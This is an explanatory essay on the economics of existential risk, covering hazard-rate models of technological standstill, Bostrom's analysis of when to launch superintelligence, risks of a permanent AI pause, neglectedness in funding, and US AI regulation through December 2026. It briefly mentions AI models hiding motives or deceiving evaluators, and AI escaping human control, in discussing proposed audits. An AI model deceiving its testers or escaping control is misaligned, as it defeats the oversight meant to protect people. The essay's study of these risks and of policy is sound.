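Cumulative existential risk is the hazard rate, meaning the risk of existential catastrophe per unit of time, added up over all future time. Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if this total is finite, so the hazard rate has to fall towards zero fast enough for that. In a technological standstill, the hazard rate stays at some positive constant δ, so the chance of surviving to time t is e^(−δt), which shrinks towards zero as t grows.

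For today's hazard rate, Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 0.1 percent a year, a figure that the economist Nicholas Stern assumed in his 2007 review of climate policy. If it never changed, humanity would have about a 37 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years and a 0.005 percent chance of lasting 10,000. Lower rates give very different results:

| Constant hazard rate | Survival for 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
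|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year | 90.5% | 36.8% | 0.005% |
| 0.036% a year | 96.5% | 69.8% | 2.7% |
| 0.002% a year | 99.8% | 98.0% | 81.9% |
| 1 in 870,000 a year | 99.99% | 99.9% | 98.9% |

The two middle rows use Toby Ord's estimates. More than half of the risk he sees this century comes from AI, mostly from systems that don't exist yet and that a standstill would prevent. Without AI, his figures for engineered pandemics, nuclear war and climate change come to about 0.036 percent a year. Much of the pandemic risk also depends on future biotechnology, and leaving out engineered pandemics as well reduces the total to 0.002 percent a year. The bottom row is an upper estimate of the risk from natural disasters such as asteroids, which researchers inferred from the record of past catastrophes and from how long mammal species usually last.

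The present hazard rate is clearly above zero, but that alone is little evidence about the risk over the next thousand years. A standstill that began before anyone built the most dangerous technologies might be fairly safe for a very long time. The hazard rate could also change while technology stood still. Governments might lower it a great deal by dismantling warheads and stockpiling food, though not to zero while people still knew how to rebuild the weapons. It could rise if more people learned how to make a dangerous pathogen.

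### Time spent at each level of technology

Showing that a standstill is dangerous does not show that progress is safer. To compare them, Trammell and Aschenbrenner first assume that the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, A, which includes defences as well as weapons. They then add up the risk level by level instead of year by year:

∫₀^∞ δ(Aₜ) dt = ∫ δ(A) × (1/Ȧ) dA, taken from today's level A₀ upwards.

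Here Ȧ is the speed at which technology is advancing as it passes level A, so 1/Ȧ measures the time spent there. Faster progress means less time at each level and so less risk from it. Suppose humanity has to pass through a range of technology levels where the hazard rate is 0.2 percent a year. It has an 82 percent chance of surviving if the passage takes 100 years and a 90 percent chance if it takes 50. If technology stops partway, humanity stays in that range and continues to face the 0.2 percent annual risk.

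Faster technological progress would bring forward dangerous technologies that humanity would have had to face eventually. The yearly risk might rise during the acceleration, which could give people living through it the impression that it increases the total risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk may have been much lower then, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again, and enough repetitions would presumably end in disaster.

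If the hazard rate never falls towards zero, however, cumulative risk is infinite and catastrophe is certain at any speed of progress, including zero. A standstill would then not deprive humanity of a chance of lasting survival. The case against a standstill therefore also depends on the claim that continued progress would eventually make the world safe.

### Why a richer society might become safer

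Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer an economic reason to believe this claim. In their second model, a society with technology A could consume at most A. It chooses a fraction x to consume and gives up the rest for safety, either by spending money on it or by banning profitable but risky products. The hazard rate is

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β,

where δ̄ is a constant. They assume that α is above 0, so technology becomes more dangerous if policy stays the same. They also assume that β is greater than α, which means a society can reduce the danger by holding its consumption steady and devoting all further growth to safety. If this were impossible, nothing short of giving up nearly all consumption could prevent a catastrophe. Finally, β is above 1, so each additional sacrifice reduces the risk by less than the one before.

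A planner chooses x at every moment to maximise expected utility, and may discount the future as heavily as governments usually do. While the society is poor, extra consumption is worth more than the safety the same resources could buy, so the planner spends nothing on safety and the hazard rate rises. As the society gets richer, extra consumption matters less and people have more to lose, so the planner starts to give up consumption for safety and the hazard rate eventually falls. The two economists call this pattern an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar rise and fall that others have proposed for pollution.

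In Jones's models, how far the hazard rate falls depends on γ, the coefficient of relative risk aversion. On the planner's best path, the benefit of consuming 1 percent more balances the expected loss from the extra danger, which is proportional to the hazard rate multiplied by the value of humanity's future. If γ is above 1, utility has an upper limit, so the value of the future levels off while the benefit of extra consumption shrinks towards zero. The hazard rate must then shrink towards zero too, which gives humanity a chance of surviving indefinitely. If γ is below 1, the benefit of extra consumption and the value of the future grow together, and the hazard rate settles at a constant above zero. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard rate falls too slowly to prevent an eventual catastrophe.

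Economists disagree about γ. Some evidence put it at about 0.3 to 0.8 in Jones's framework. If γ were in that range here, even a society that followed the planner's best policy would be certain to destroy itself eventually.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example sets γ at 1.5, economic growth at 2 percent and today's hazard rate at 0.1 percent. The hazard rate rises for roughly another 25 years and then declines, and humanity has about a 65 percent chance of surviving indefinitely. Stopping technology for good would reduce that chance to zero, as would very slow progress. If technology grew only as a power of time, with these values it would have to grow faster than the fifth power for humanity to have any chance of surviving indefinitely.

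A temporary change of pace matters far less. In the same example, jumping ten years ahead raises the chance of survival by only about 0.7 percentage points, and standing still for ten years at today's hazard rate would lower it by about the same amount. The model therefore gives a strong reason not to stop permanently, but only a weak reason not to pause.

### Doubts about a safer future

The astronomer Carl Sagan described the present as a "time of perils", in which humanity has the power to destroy itself but has not yet learned to control that power. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, doubts that this period will end soon. People who think existential risk is high usually blame powerful new technology. Future technology will be more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that the risk will rise.

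Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad finds few details about how this would happen or how much it would help. Greater international unity might lead governments to consider everyone's safety instead of only their own citizens'. But India and China each contain more than 15 percent of the world's population, and the United States about 4 percent, so a world government would consider at most 25 times as many people as any of these three does now. Thorstad thinks the risk would have to fall by a much larger factor. Governments could also become more patient, but voters might reject one that was much more patient than they were.

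The safe period would also have to come soon. If the risk is 20 percent per century, humanity has a 64 percent chance of surviving two centuries, but only about a 1 in 70,000 chance of surviving fifty.

Thorstad also criticised an earlier version of the economic model, which Aschenbrenner published alone in 2020. He objected that consumption drove the risk in that version, while the dangers that worry most researchers, such as AI and bioterrorism, come from technology. The newer model meets this objection by letting technology raise the hazard rate directly. It does less to meet another of his objections, that safety technology can itself be dangerous. A system for deflecting asteroids away from the earth could also direct one towards it, so spending more on safety might not reduce the total risk.

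His most serious objection is that real governments do not behave like the planner. Each country has a reason to leave the cost of preventing extinction to others. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of the earlier model from 2019, one commenter argued that fear of being conquered can lead countries to build dangerous technology however rich they are. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting failure of policy could reverse their result. Governments underfund asteroid defence and pandemic prevention even by their own cost-benefit rules, which suggests that such failures are common but does not show that they will last for ever.

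If Thorstad is right, a standstill begins to look better. If progress raised the annual hazard rate to 1 percent and kept it there, humanity would last 100 years on average, compared with 1,000 years at a constant 0.1 percent. Someone concerned about the next ten generations might reasonably choose the standstill, but anyone who wants humanity to last for millions of years should still prefer progress if it has even a modest chance of leading to safety, because humanity has practically no chance of lasting that long at a constant 0.1 percent.

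### Dangers that come from progress itself

Nuclear weapons remain dangerous for as long as they exist, even if technology stands still. If all existential risk were transition risk, which comes from developing or deploying new technology, a standstill would be perfectly safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model transition risk by multiplying the hazard rate by Ȧ^ζ, where Ȧ is the speed of technological progress. When ζ is 1, doubling the speed doubles the yearly risk but halves the time for which people face it, so unless policy changes, the total risk depends only on how far technology advances. When ζ is above 1, faster progress increases the total risk, as it might if companies in a hurry skipped their tests.

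When the planner responds with the best policy, faster progress reduces the total risk under a wider range of conditions. This is partly because one sacrifice in the model protects against every experiment under way at the time. Monitoring wastewater for new pathogens works this way, because one network can detect leaks from many laboratories. But each laboratory needs its own protective equipment, and running two experiments at once doesn't make the equipment cheaper.

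The real world has both kinds of risk. In a newer version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that when any risky technology already exists, the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero and could easily be high. According to a passage from this version quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), that rate can be limited, because faster growth may add to transition risk, but it "remains positive" as long as existing technology poses some danger. This is a reason not to stop growth permanently, though the rate that minimises risk could still be lower than today's.

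These results also assume that all technologies speed up or slow down together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a simple example where they don't. The hazard rate is the level of dangerous technology multiplied by a safety factor that falls as 1/(1 + t)², regardless of other developments. Humanity may survive if the dangerous technology grows a little more slowly than in proportion to time, but catastrophe is certain if it grows a little faster.

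Slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, as Bostrom proposed in 2002, could therefore be safer than changing the pace of all technology. The argument against a standstill doesn't apply to a ban on mirror life, which would leave nearly all other biology free to advance. A ban on advanced AI is a harder case, because AI can speed up research in almost every field, including vaccines. Banning it would slow work on many defences, but people could still develop them.

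### When a long delay is worth it

Even a delay of decades can raise the chance of survival if people use the time to make a dangerous technology safer. Suppose they could develop it now, with a transition risk of p₀, or wait D years and face a lower risk, p₁. Suppose also that once the technology is safely in place, it removes the background risk. Waiting is then safer if

e^(−δD) × (1 − p₁) > 1 − p₀.

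Fifty years at an annual hazard rate of 0.1 percent lowers the chance of survival by about 4.9 percent. If the transition risk is 10 percent today, going ahead gives humanity a 90 percent chance of survival. If fifty years of research would lower that risk to 4 percent, waiting raises the chance of survival to 91.3 percent. If research would lower the risk only to 6 percent, waiting reduces the chance of survival to 89.4 percent. The two choices are equally good if the transition risk falls to about 5.4 percent. With the lower annual hazard rate of 0.036 percent, the transition risk would have to fall only to 8.4 percent.

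In a 2021 model by D. Binder, people should keep waiting as long as another year of research raises the chance of a safe transition by more than a year of background risk lowers it. With a transition risk of 10 percent and a background risk of 0.1 percent a year, another year is worthwhile if it reduces the transition risk by more than 0.09 percentage points. This does not seem hard to achieve, at least at first. But a ban that also drove safety researchers out of the field would expose humanity to the background risk without making the transition safer.

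If the technology would not remove the background risk, delaying it would do even less harm, because humanity would face the same nuclear weapons and pathogens with or without it.

### Counting only people alive today

A delay that makes humanity safer can be terrible for the people who have to wait. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out when people alive today should want superintelligence if they care only about the length and quality of their own lives. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average. A successful superintelligence would cure ageing and keep everyone's yearly chance of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If p is the chance that it kills everyone, launching it at once is better than never launching it when

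(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any p below about 97 percent. The threshold depends heavily on the promised lifespan. If people could expect to live only 60 more years instead of 1,400, it would fall to 33 percent.

Bostrom then assumes that the risk falls while people wait. If it starts at 50 percent and research reduces it by a tenth each year, the best delay under his formula is about nine years. If it starts at 10 percent, people should launch at once. Long delays are best only when the initial risk is very high and research progresses at a moderate rate. If research is very slow, waiting achieves little, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough.

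Whether the fifty-year delay is worthwhile depends heavily on whose lives are counted. Waiting until the transition risk falls from 10 to 4 percent raises humanity's chance of survival from 90 to 91.3 percent. But in Bostrom's model, about 71 percent of the people alive today would die during the wait, and average life expectancy would be about 410 years instead of 1,260. Even people willing to give up a tenth of their expected years for future generations could accept only a delay of less than five years.

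The model therefore provides almost no evidence on whether a standstill is an existential risk. It shows that people alive today could lose a great deal from one, which would be true even if humanity survived for a billion years. Bostrom acknowledges this limit and leaves the interests of future generations for later work. He also considers ways to extend life without superintelligence. If medicine alone could reduce ageing by 90 percent within a few years, a fifty-year wait would carry less risk of death than a ten-year wait does now.

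Bostrom often favours developing a system quickly and then pausing for a few months or years before launch, because he thinks safety research will go fastest once developers have a finished system to test. When he adds risk aversion and discounting to his analysis, the best delay usually becomes somewhat longer. He cautions that the analysis alone does not support any particular policy.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds Bostrom's paper reckless despite this caution. He objects that Bostrom counts only existing people and measures their well-being instead of asking what they want. Many people care what happens after they die, and Häggström doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. He argues that developers should get informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population before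 building superintelligence, and complains that Bostrom never mentions consent.

Nobody seems to have asked the public Häggström's question, so he can only guess at the answer. But he is right that the 97 percent threshold leaves out people's concern for their grandchildren's grandchildren, or simply for humanity continuing. To people with that concern, extinction is a much greater loss than their own 40 years. Bostrom considers only concern for relatives alive today, and he argues that young people's concern for their parents roughly balances old people's concern for their grandchildren. Concern for people not yet born isn't balanced in this way, because they have no concern for anyone alive today.

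### Whether a pause could become permanent

A standstill threatens survival mainly if it lasts for centuries, and Bostrom gives several reasons why a pause on AI meant to be temporary might last that long. When the planned end date arrives, leaders may decide to wait a little longer, and they may do so again and again. Younger leaders may also replace those who grow old, so that the people in charge are always healthy enough to prefer waiting.

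The risk that a pause becomes permanent also depends on its form. If the leading company stops to test its system, the pause ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last longer, especially if it grows out of a popular movement that makes the idea of superintelligence shameful. A strictly enforced worldwide treaty is the most likely to become permanent, because nobody could continue the work elsewhere. A weakly enforced treaty avoids this problem but may leave development to the least cooperative countries.

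Bostrom had already raised the possibility of a permanent ban in a 2023 interview with the British outlet UnHerd, excerpted in *Bostrom Goes Unheard* (Mowshowitz, 2023). He said that fear of AI might grow until nobody could say anything positive about it and humanity never developed it. He thought humanity might then die out in some other way, perhaps through synthetic biology. He compared public fear to a wrecking ball that nobody can control precisely. He considered a permanent ban unlikely and said that the best level of concern was "slightly greater than what we currently have", though some commentators took his remarks to mean that he had stopped worrying about AI.

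Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that has long warned about AI, agreed that never building advanced AI would be a catastrophe. But he thought that too weak a reaction was "hugely more likely, and hugely more costly". He expects some overreaction in any realistic future that goes well, because governments rarely get their response exactly right. A society that waits much too long to build AI can still correct that mistake, but it may not be able to recover from building AI too early.

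Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, mostly sides with Bensinger. He put the chance that humanity would never build such AI at between 1 and 10 percent, assuming that building it was not especially difficult and that civilisation survived for at least a few decades. He doubts that a society's choices stay locked in for long. He would rather never build AI than take a large risk of extinction, but he would accept some risk, above 2 percent and far below 50 percent, to avoid a permanent ban. He is more concerned that the public will worry about the wrong things and demand precautions that do not help.

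In 2023 Bostrom reasoned that if attitudes kept changing as fast as they had over the previous year, the world would soon be close to a permanent ban. Three years later, most Americans told pollsters that AI was moving too fast but did not want to stop it. The polling so far supports Bensinger and Mowshowitz, though a serious accident could change opinion quickly.

The economist Robin Hanson gives a more general reason why excessive caution might last. He argues that for most of history the world contained many societies with different norms, and those with harmful norms tended to shrink, lose wars or copy their more successful neighbours. Now an international elite shares many values, and governments often adopt similar rules on issues like nuclear power and medical trials. Wealth and peace also protect societies from the consequences of bad norms. Hanson calls the result cultural drift,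 in which norms keep changing but competition now removes few of the harmful ones. His main example is falling birth rates, but a worldwide norm against new technology could persist in the same way.

Outside competition can end a country's technological stagnation, as it did in Japan. Its rulers restricted foreign contact for more than two centuries, until the arrival of American steamships in 1853 made it clear how far the country had fallen behind. Within a few decades Japan had built railways and a modern navy. If every country had adopted the same policy, no foreign steamships would have arrived to prompt this change.

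Hanson's argument makes a standstill of several centuries more plausible, but an endless one is harder to defend. He himself expects small, insular groups with many children, such as the Amish, to outgrow the dominant culture eventually, and their descendants might have different attitudes to technology. A 300-year standstill would still lower humanity's chance of survival by about 26 percent if the annual hazard rate were 0.1 percent, but by less than 1 percent if it were 0.002 percent.

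Competition is also a poor way to correct norms about existential risk. It rewards societies that grow rich and win wars, and a reckless society can do both for a long time before causing a catastrophe that kills its cautious neighbours too. The rivalry between the United States and China makes a permanent ban on AI unlikely at present, but it also makes it harder for either country to pause long enough to make AI safer.

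## Whether neglected work gains value when society grows cautious

When the public grows wary of technology, governments may start paying for safety work that only a few donors used to support, or stop paying for a protective technology that voters dislike, as the United States did with some mRNA vaccines. Anyone with a limited budget for reducing existential risk has to decide whether to work on problems that have public attention or on neglected ones. The choice depends on marginal value, which is the good done by the next unit of money or work. Neglected work often has a high marginal value because nobody has taken the best opportunities yet, but people may also neglect work because it achieves nothing.

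### Caring more than society does

In *Neglectedness and impact* (2014), the careers-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours argues that a person who cares about some output K times more than society does should expect about K times the return from investing in it, other things being equal. For example, someone who cares ten times as much as the average person about animal suffering should expect spending on reducing it to do about ten times as much good, by their own values, as other spending.

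The derivation assumes that society spends its money sensibly by its own values. It takes the best opportunities first, and as returns diminish it moves money between causes until the last dollar does equally well in each. Call the value of that last dollar λ. Suppose that society values a unit of safety at v, and that a dollar buys s more units. Then

v × s = λ,

because otherwise society would have moved money into safety or out of it. A donor who values safety K times as much gets

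K × v × s = K × λ

from the same dollar. If the donor agrees with society about everything else, a dollar spent elsewhere is worth only λ, so safety is K times better. It doesn't matter how quickly returns diminish, because society's spending has already adjusted to that.

In this model, a donor's money achieves less as society comes to share the donor's concern. If the donor values safety ten times as much as society does, and society comes to value it twice as much as before, the ratio K falls from 10 to 5. Society funds the next-best projects and leaves the donor with weaker ones. But caution can also make society value a protective technology less. K then rises for that technology, and a donor who still believes in it can fund good projects that the government has dropped.

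The result applies only to opportunities that society is almost willing to take. Society has judged these nearly good enough, so a donor who values their output more than society does can expect them to be very good. An opportunity that society has never seriously considered might be arbitrarily bad. Of the measures that Shulman and Thornley discuss, a network for detecting new pathogens is close to what governments already fund, while a refuge for rebuilding civilisation is not. A donor who is unusually worried about extinction can expect a high return from expanding the network, but would have to evaluate the refuge from scratch.

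As 80,000 Hours notes, the relevant comparison is with the marginal funder, the person who cares least about a cause among those who still pay for it. A donor may care ten times as much about AI risk as the average voter, but no more than the foundations that already fund AI safety. For that donor, K could be close to 1.

Laws complicate the argument further because they usually trade one good for another. Society might see a regulation's benefits and drawbacks as nearly equal, and so accept it but not push for it. Someone more worried about extinction would see the same regulation as very valuable, and the K-times reasoning would seem to imply an infinite return, but the organisation doesn't accept that conclusion because other people with similar values are probably already pushing for the change. It thinks the return is at least as good as the simple model implies, but can't say whether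 it is much better. As the public grows more cautious, it may come to see more safety laws as nearly balanced in this way.

The assumption that society spends sensibly is also doubtful. American voters tend to reward disaster relief but not preparation, so governments may underfund even very cost-effective protection. Where they do, a donor with ordinary values can do much better than average, and K is a poor guide to how much better.

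### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

A more common method breaks marginal value into parts that people can estimate separately. In 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, the good done by an extra dollar is the product of three factors:

- Importance = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- Tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
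- Neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

Importance measures how good it would be to solve the whole problem. Tractability measures how much of the problem a given percentage increase in resources would solve. Neglectedness is high when a problem receives few resources, because a 1 percent increase is then small. Multiplying the factors cancels the percentages, so the formula is true by definition. It helps only if the factors are easier to estimate than their product.

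Some problems are far more neglected than others. The framework compares about $300 billion a year for global health with less than $100 million for work against factory farming, more than a thousandfold difference. 80,000 Hours also thinks that returns most likely diminish logarithmically, so each doubling of resources solves about the same share of a problem. If R is the money already going to a problem, the share solved grows with ln R, and the next dollar adds an amount proportional to 1/R. An extra dollar therefore does 100 times as much good in a cause with a hundredth of the funding, if the two causes are equally important and tractable.

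Public hostility can upset this calculation by reducing tractability as well as funding. Suppose two kinds of vaccine would reduce existential risk equally if scientists fully developed them. The popular one receives $1 billion a year and the unpopular one $10 million. People who distrust the unpopular vaccine may refuse to join its trials, and regulators may take longer to approve it.

| Vaccine | Yearly funding | Share of the problem solved by 1% more funding | Share solved by an extra $100,000 | Value compared with the popular vaccine |
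|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | $1 billion | 0.02% | 0.0002% | 1 |
| Unpopular, equally tractable | $10 million | 0.02% | 0.02% | 100 times |
| Unpopular, 20 times less tractable | $10 million | 0.001% | 0.001% | 5 times |
| Unpopular, 200 times less tractable | $10 million | 0.0001% | 0.0001% | Half |

The unpopular vaccine has 100 times less funding, so it remains the better investment unless it is also more than 100 times less tractable. A donor therefore needs to know whether public dislike of a technology has reduced its funding by a larger factor than its tractability.

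A two-hundredfold loss of tractability would be unusual. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, a post on a forum for effective altruism, the movement 80,000 Hours belongs to, starts with a problem that people have a 10 percent chance of solving if they double their resources. If the problem were ten times more tractable, one doubling would almost certainly solve it. If it were ten times less tractable, they would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, for the same 10 percent chance. Most problems that are solvable in principle seem to fall between these extremes.

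The post allows exceptions, including problems that nobody has a plan for and problems where the next doubling of resources would achieve unusually little. A legal ban can create the second kind. A commenter describes an excellent project to reduce air pollution in China that foreign donors could not legally fund.

Neglected work is most likely to gain value when opponents have cut its funding but left it legal. Florida prohibits releasing particles to affect the climate, so a donor cannot fund an outdoor test of solar geoengineering there, however little others are spending. HHS withdrew federal money from mRNA vaccines but did not make the research illegal, so a foundation could still pay for a trial that the government had dropped. The vaccine would lose value only to the extent that fewer people volunteered for the trial or later took it.

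### Reasons to distrust neglectedness

A cause can be so neglected that work on it is hard to start. *A cause can be too neglected* describes the difficulty of helping fish bred as bait, a problem on which almost nobody was working. Whoever begins has to build knowledge from nothing, hire people with no experience and persuade donors who have never heard of the issue. The formula fails completely where nobody has spent anything, since any increase from zero is infinite in percentage terms. One commenter suggests that a large investment may cover these set-up costs and leave money for the work itself, while a small one would be used up by them.

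Set-up costs are less of an obstacle to funding a protective technology that has just become unpopular, because someone has already paid them. The cancelled mRNA projects, for example, had laboratories, data and trained staff. A donor who acts quickly can keep such a team together, but may have to assemble a new one after a five-year delay.

Another objection is that some work produces nothing until someone finishes it. *Against neglectedness* calls such cases "clustered value problems" and gives vaccines and the elimination of a disease as examples. If the total amount of work needed is fixed, every hour contributes equally to the result, so an early hour is worth no more than a late one.

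This objection is less damaging when nobody knows how much work a project will take. Suppose a vaccine will succeed once total spending passes some threshold between $1 million and $1 trillion, and the threshold is equally likely to fall within any doubling of spending. The range contains about 20 doublings, so each adds about 5 percentage points to the chance of success. Expected returns are then logarithmic, even though the actual benefit comes all at once. The objection is stronger when people know roughly what success will cost. When Covid-19 appeared, raising spending from $1 million to $2 million had no real chance of getting a vaccine to billions of people, while raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion could make a large difference.

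The most worrying possibility is that other people neglect a cause because they know of a good reason not to fund it. If all donors had the same values and information, they would move their money until an extra dollar did equal good in every funded cause. A cause would get no money only if its first dollar did less good than that, so neglect would be a sign of a bad cause. Real donors are neither so rational nor so well informed, but some of them understand their field better than a newcomer does. 80,000 Hours accepts that neglect is a good sign only if people neglect a problem for bad reasons. Few organisations try to slow ageing, for example, partly because many scientists think it would be very hard.

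A donor should therefore look for an explanation of the neglect that is unrelated to how much good the work would do. A difference in values is one, which is why the K-times result is often more informative than a dollar total. Some public opposition is another, since people who believe that aircraft already spray chemicals have no special knowledge of whether a two-kilogram balloon experiment would be useful.

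But sometimes the public has a good reason to be cautious. When the American government stopped funding research that makes pathogens more dangerous, it left a gap that someone applying the formula naively would want to fill. A private donor who did so might pay for the danger the government had tried to remove. That donor is also likely to be whoever most underestimates the danger, since others will have considered the same opportunity and declined. Public caution can make both protective work and defunded dangerous work cheaper to support.

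Some causes also benefit from having many supporters. *Neglectedness is overrated* points out that a broad coalition ended slavery in the British Empire while slavery was still very profitable. That shows how much a large movement can achieve, but someone deciding whether to join one still has to compare what they would add as one more supporter with what they could do elsewhere.

### The argument that society will regulate AI anyway

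A cause that looks neglected now may later attract plenty of money and attention. In late 2023 Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch, a group that studies trends in AI, argued that this was happening to AI regulation. Many people who worried about AI had assumed everyone else would ignore the danger until it was too late. But that year leading scientists had warned of extinction, Congress had held hearings, Britain had hosted an international summit and President Biden had signed an executive order on AI safety. AI still had very little effect on the economy, and Barnett expected governments to adopt stricter and broader rules as that effect grew.

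His first premise was that people think ahead and often rely on well-informed experts. The second was that AI would improve visibly over years, giving researchers time to demonstrate how it fails and officials time to respond. The third was that people naturally care whether AI will kill them, so their concern does not depend on a small group of activists.

He estimated a 60 to 90 percent chance that, before 2035, the United States would adopt sensible rules for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. Such rules might require a developer to test a model in a simulated world, question it after altering its internal settings, or search its inner workings for hidden motives.

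If governments will regulate AI in any case, one more person calling for regulation adds little. Barnett wanted people concerned about existential risk to work on making the rules well targeted, and on problems nobody else would solve. His main example was value drift, a gradual, long-term change in the values of AI systems, which he thought nobody was close to addressing seriously.

He was more afraid of hasty, badly designed rules than of no rules. In 1998 Congress passed a copyright law that made it illegal to break digital locks on music and films, even for people who did nothing else unlawful. Critics think the law discouraged research on encryption and so made computers less secure, while doing little to reduce copying.

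### Whether advocates caused the early rules

Readers of Barnett's argument replied that people worried about existential risk had put a great deal of work into bringing about the events of 2023, and that governments might have done much less without it. On this view, the early successes were a reason to continue, because the trend might stop if advocates moved on to other problems, especially once companies began to lobby harder against regulation.

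Governments seem willing to regulate AI without much prompting from people who fear extinction, though the evidence is partial. The European Commission and China both acted when these advocates had hardly influenced them. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before many politicians had considered existential risk from AI. China's rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022 and its rules on deepfakes in January 2023. Later in 2023, China introduced rules for generative AI that called for checks on training data and tests of the models' outputs.

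But these rules mostly concerned other dangers. The Chinese tests mainly checked for forbidden content. The original European proposal focused on particular uses of AI, such as hiring and policing, and legislators added duties for the most capable general models only after ChatGPT appeared. Biden's order dealt more with catastrophic risk, but it came from the government that advocates had influenced most. The comparison supports Barnett's claim that regulation comes by default, but it is much weaker evidence that the default rules will address extinction.

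Even if his forecast comes true, it won't settle this question. The forecast is for a world where advocates keep working, so a strong law in 2030 might result from their efforts. The marginal value of advocacy depends on what would have happened without it, which no forecast of actual events can show.

### The record to December 2026

Barnett made his argument at a high point for American regulation. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden had signed it. In May 2025 Trump signed a law against publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. The law addressed a harm that voters could easily picture, but not the risk of advanced AI escaping human control.

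States did more. In September 2025 California passed a law that makes the largest AI developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York's governor signed a similar bill that December. The AI safety advocacy groups Encode and the Secure AI Project were among the sponsors of the California bill, so the law is not a clear example of regulation by default. The Senate had voted 99 to 1 in July to drop a proposal that would have discouraged states from regulating AI for ten years. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

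Attention to advanced AI led to many bills in Congress but no law. On 23 July 2026, representatives from both parties proposed the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits, reports of serious incidents and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that vary by developer size. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsors also wanted uniform national standards to avoid rules that differ by state. By September, members of the two chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills, according to Bullis's *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (2026).

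Eleven of these bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That same week, the House passed a bill that would have state regulators consider charging data centres the full cost of the new power they need. The public's wariness of AI had reached Congress, but the House voted on electricity costs before it voted on any of the safety bills.

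That month's alarm did not quickly change this. In the Senate, John Kennedy had a bill for an AI "kill switch", Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, and Josh Hawley had a safety bill. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on any of these proposals. Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed congressional leaders to vote on their joint bill. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) presents this as unusual cooperation. *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington* (Nix, 2026) describes growing pressure on Congress but little agreement about what to do.

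The White House responded instead with a voluntary accord, which Trump signed on 29 September with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX at a meeting meant to address Americans' fears about AI. The companies promised internal controls, an independent auditor and a committee of each board to review the results. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that Trump called the accord "morally binding". Its text left open whether the promises might later become law.

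The accord at first included no dates. In December the companies agreed to set up internal safety teams, hire auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of the year. They are due to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to hold a board committee meeting by the same date. But the promises remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

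By then Congress also had stronger proposals. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare three in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford describe as a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials limit how fast capabilities grow. That power could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research.

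None of the three would override stronger state laws, although uniform national rules had been a selling point of the original FRONTIER Act only four months earlier. This change is good evidence that politicians were taking the subject more seriously. But the SAFE AI Act had only one Republican backer, and the other two bills had none. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to take effect, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

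Barnett was right to expect politicians to pay attention. His premise that they will follow expert advice looks weaker, since one president could cancel another's order in a day and Congress has not replaced it. His forecast has eight years left to come true, but the accord would not fulfil it because the companies can withdraw. A law could fulfil the forecast and still come too late to prevent a catastrophe, for example if AI becomes able to cause one in 2029 and the rules take effect in 2031.

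### Campaigning for a law and improving it

Barnett may be right about where advocates should put their effort, even if they can still affect whether a law passes. If a law has a probability P of passing and would lower existential risk by q once passed, the expected reduction in risk is P × q. Campaigners try to raise P, while people who draft better rules or design better tests raise q.

A hypothetical law would lower existential risk by 1 percentage point. A year of campaigning would raise the law's chance of passing by 5 percentage points, while a year of expert work on its text would increase the risk reduction from 1 point to 1.1.

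| Chance that the law passes anyway | Gain from campaigning | Gain from better drafting |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.05 points | 0.02 points |
| 50% | 0.05 points | 0.05 points |
| 80% | 0.05 points | 0.08 points |

Better drafting becomes more valuable as the law becomes more likely to pass, because it helps only if the law passes. This is true even if campaigning remains just as effective. In practice, campaigning would probably become less effective once the law was almost certain to pass, since it could barely raise the chance of passage any further.

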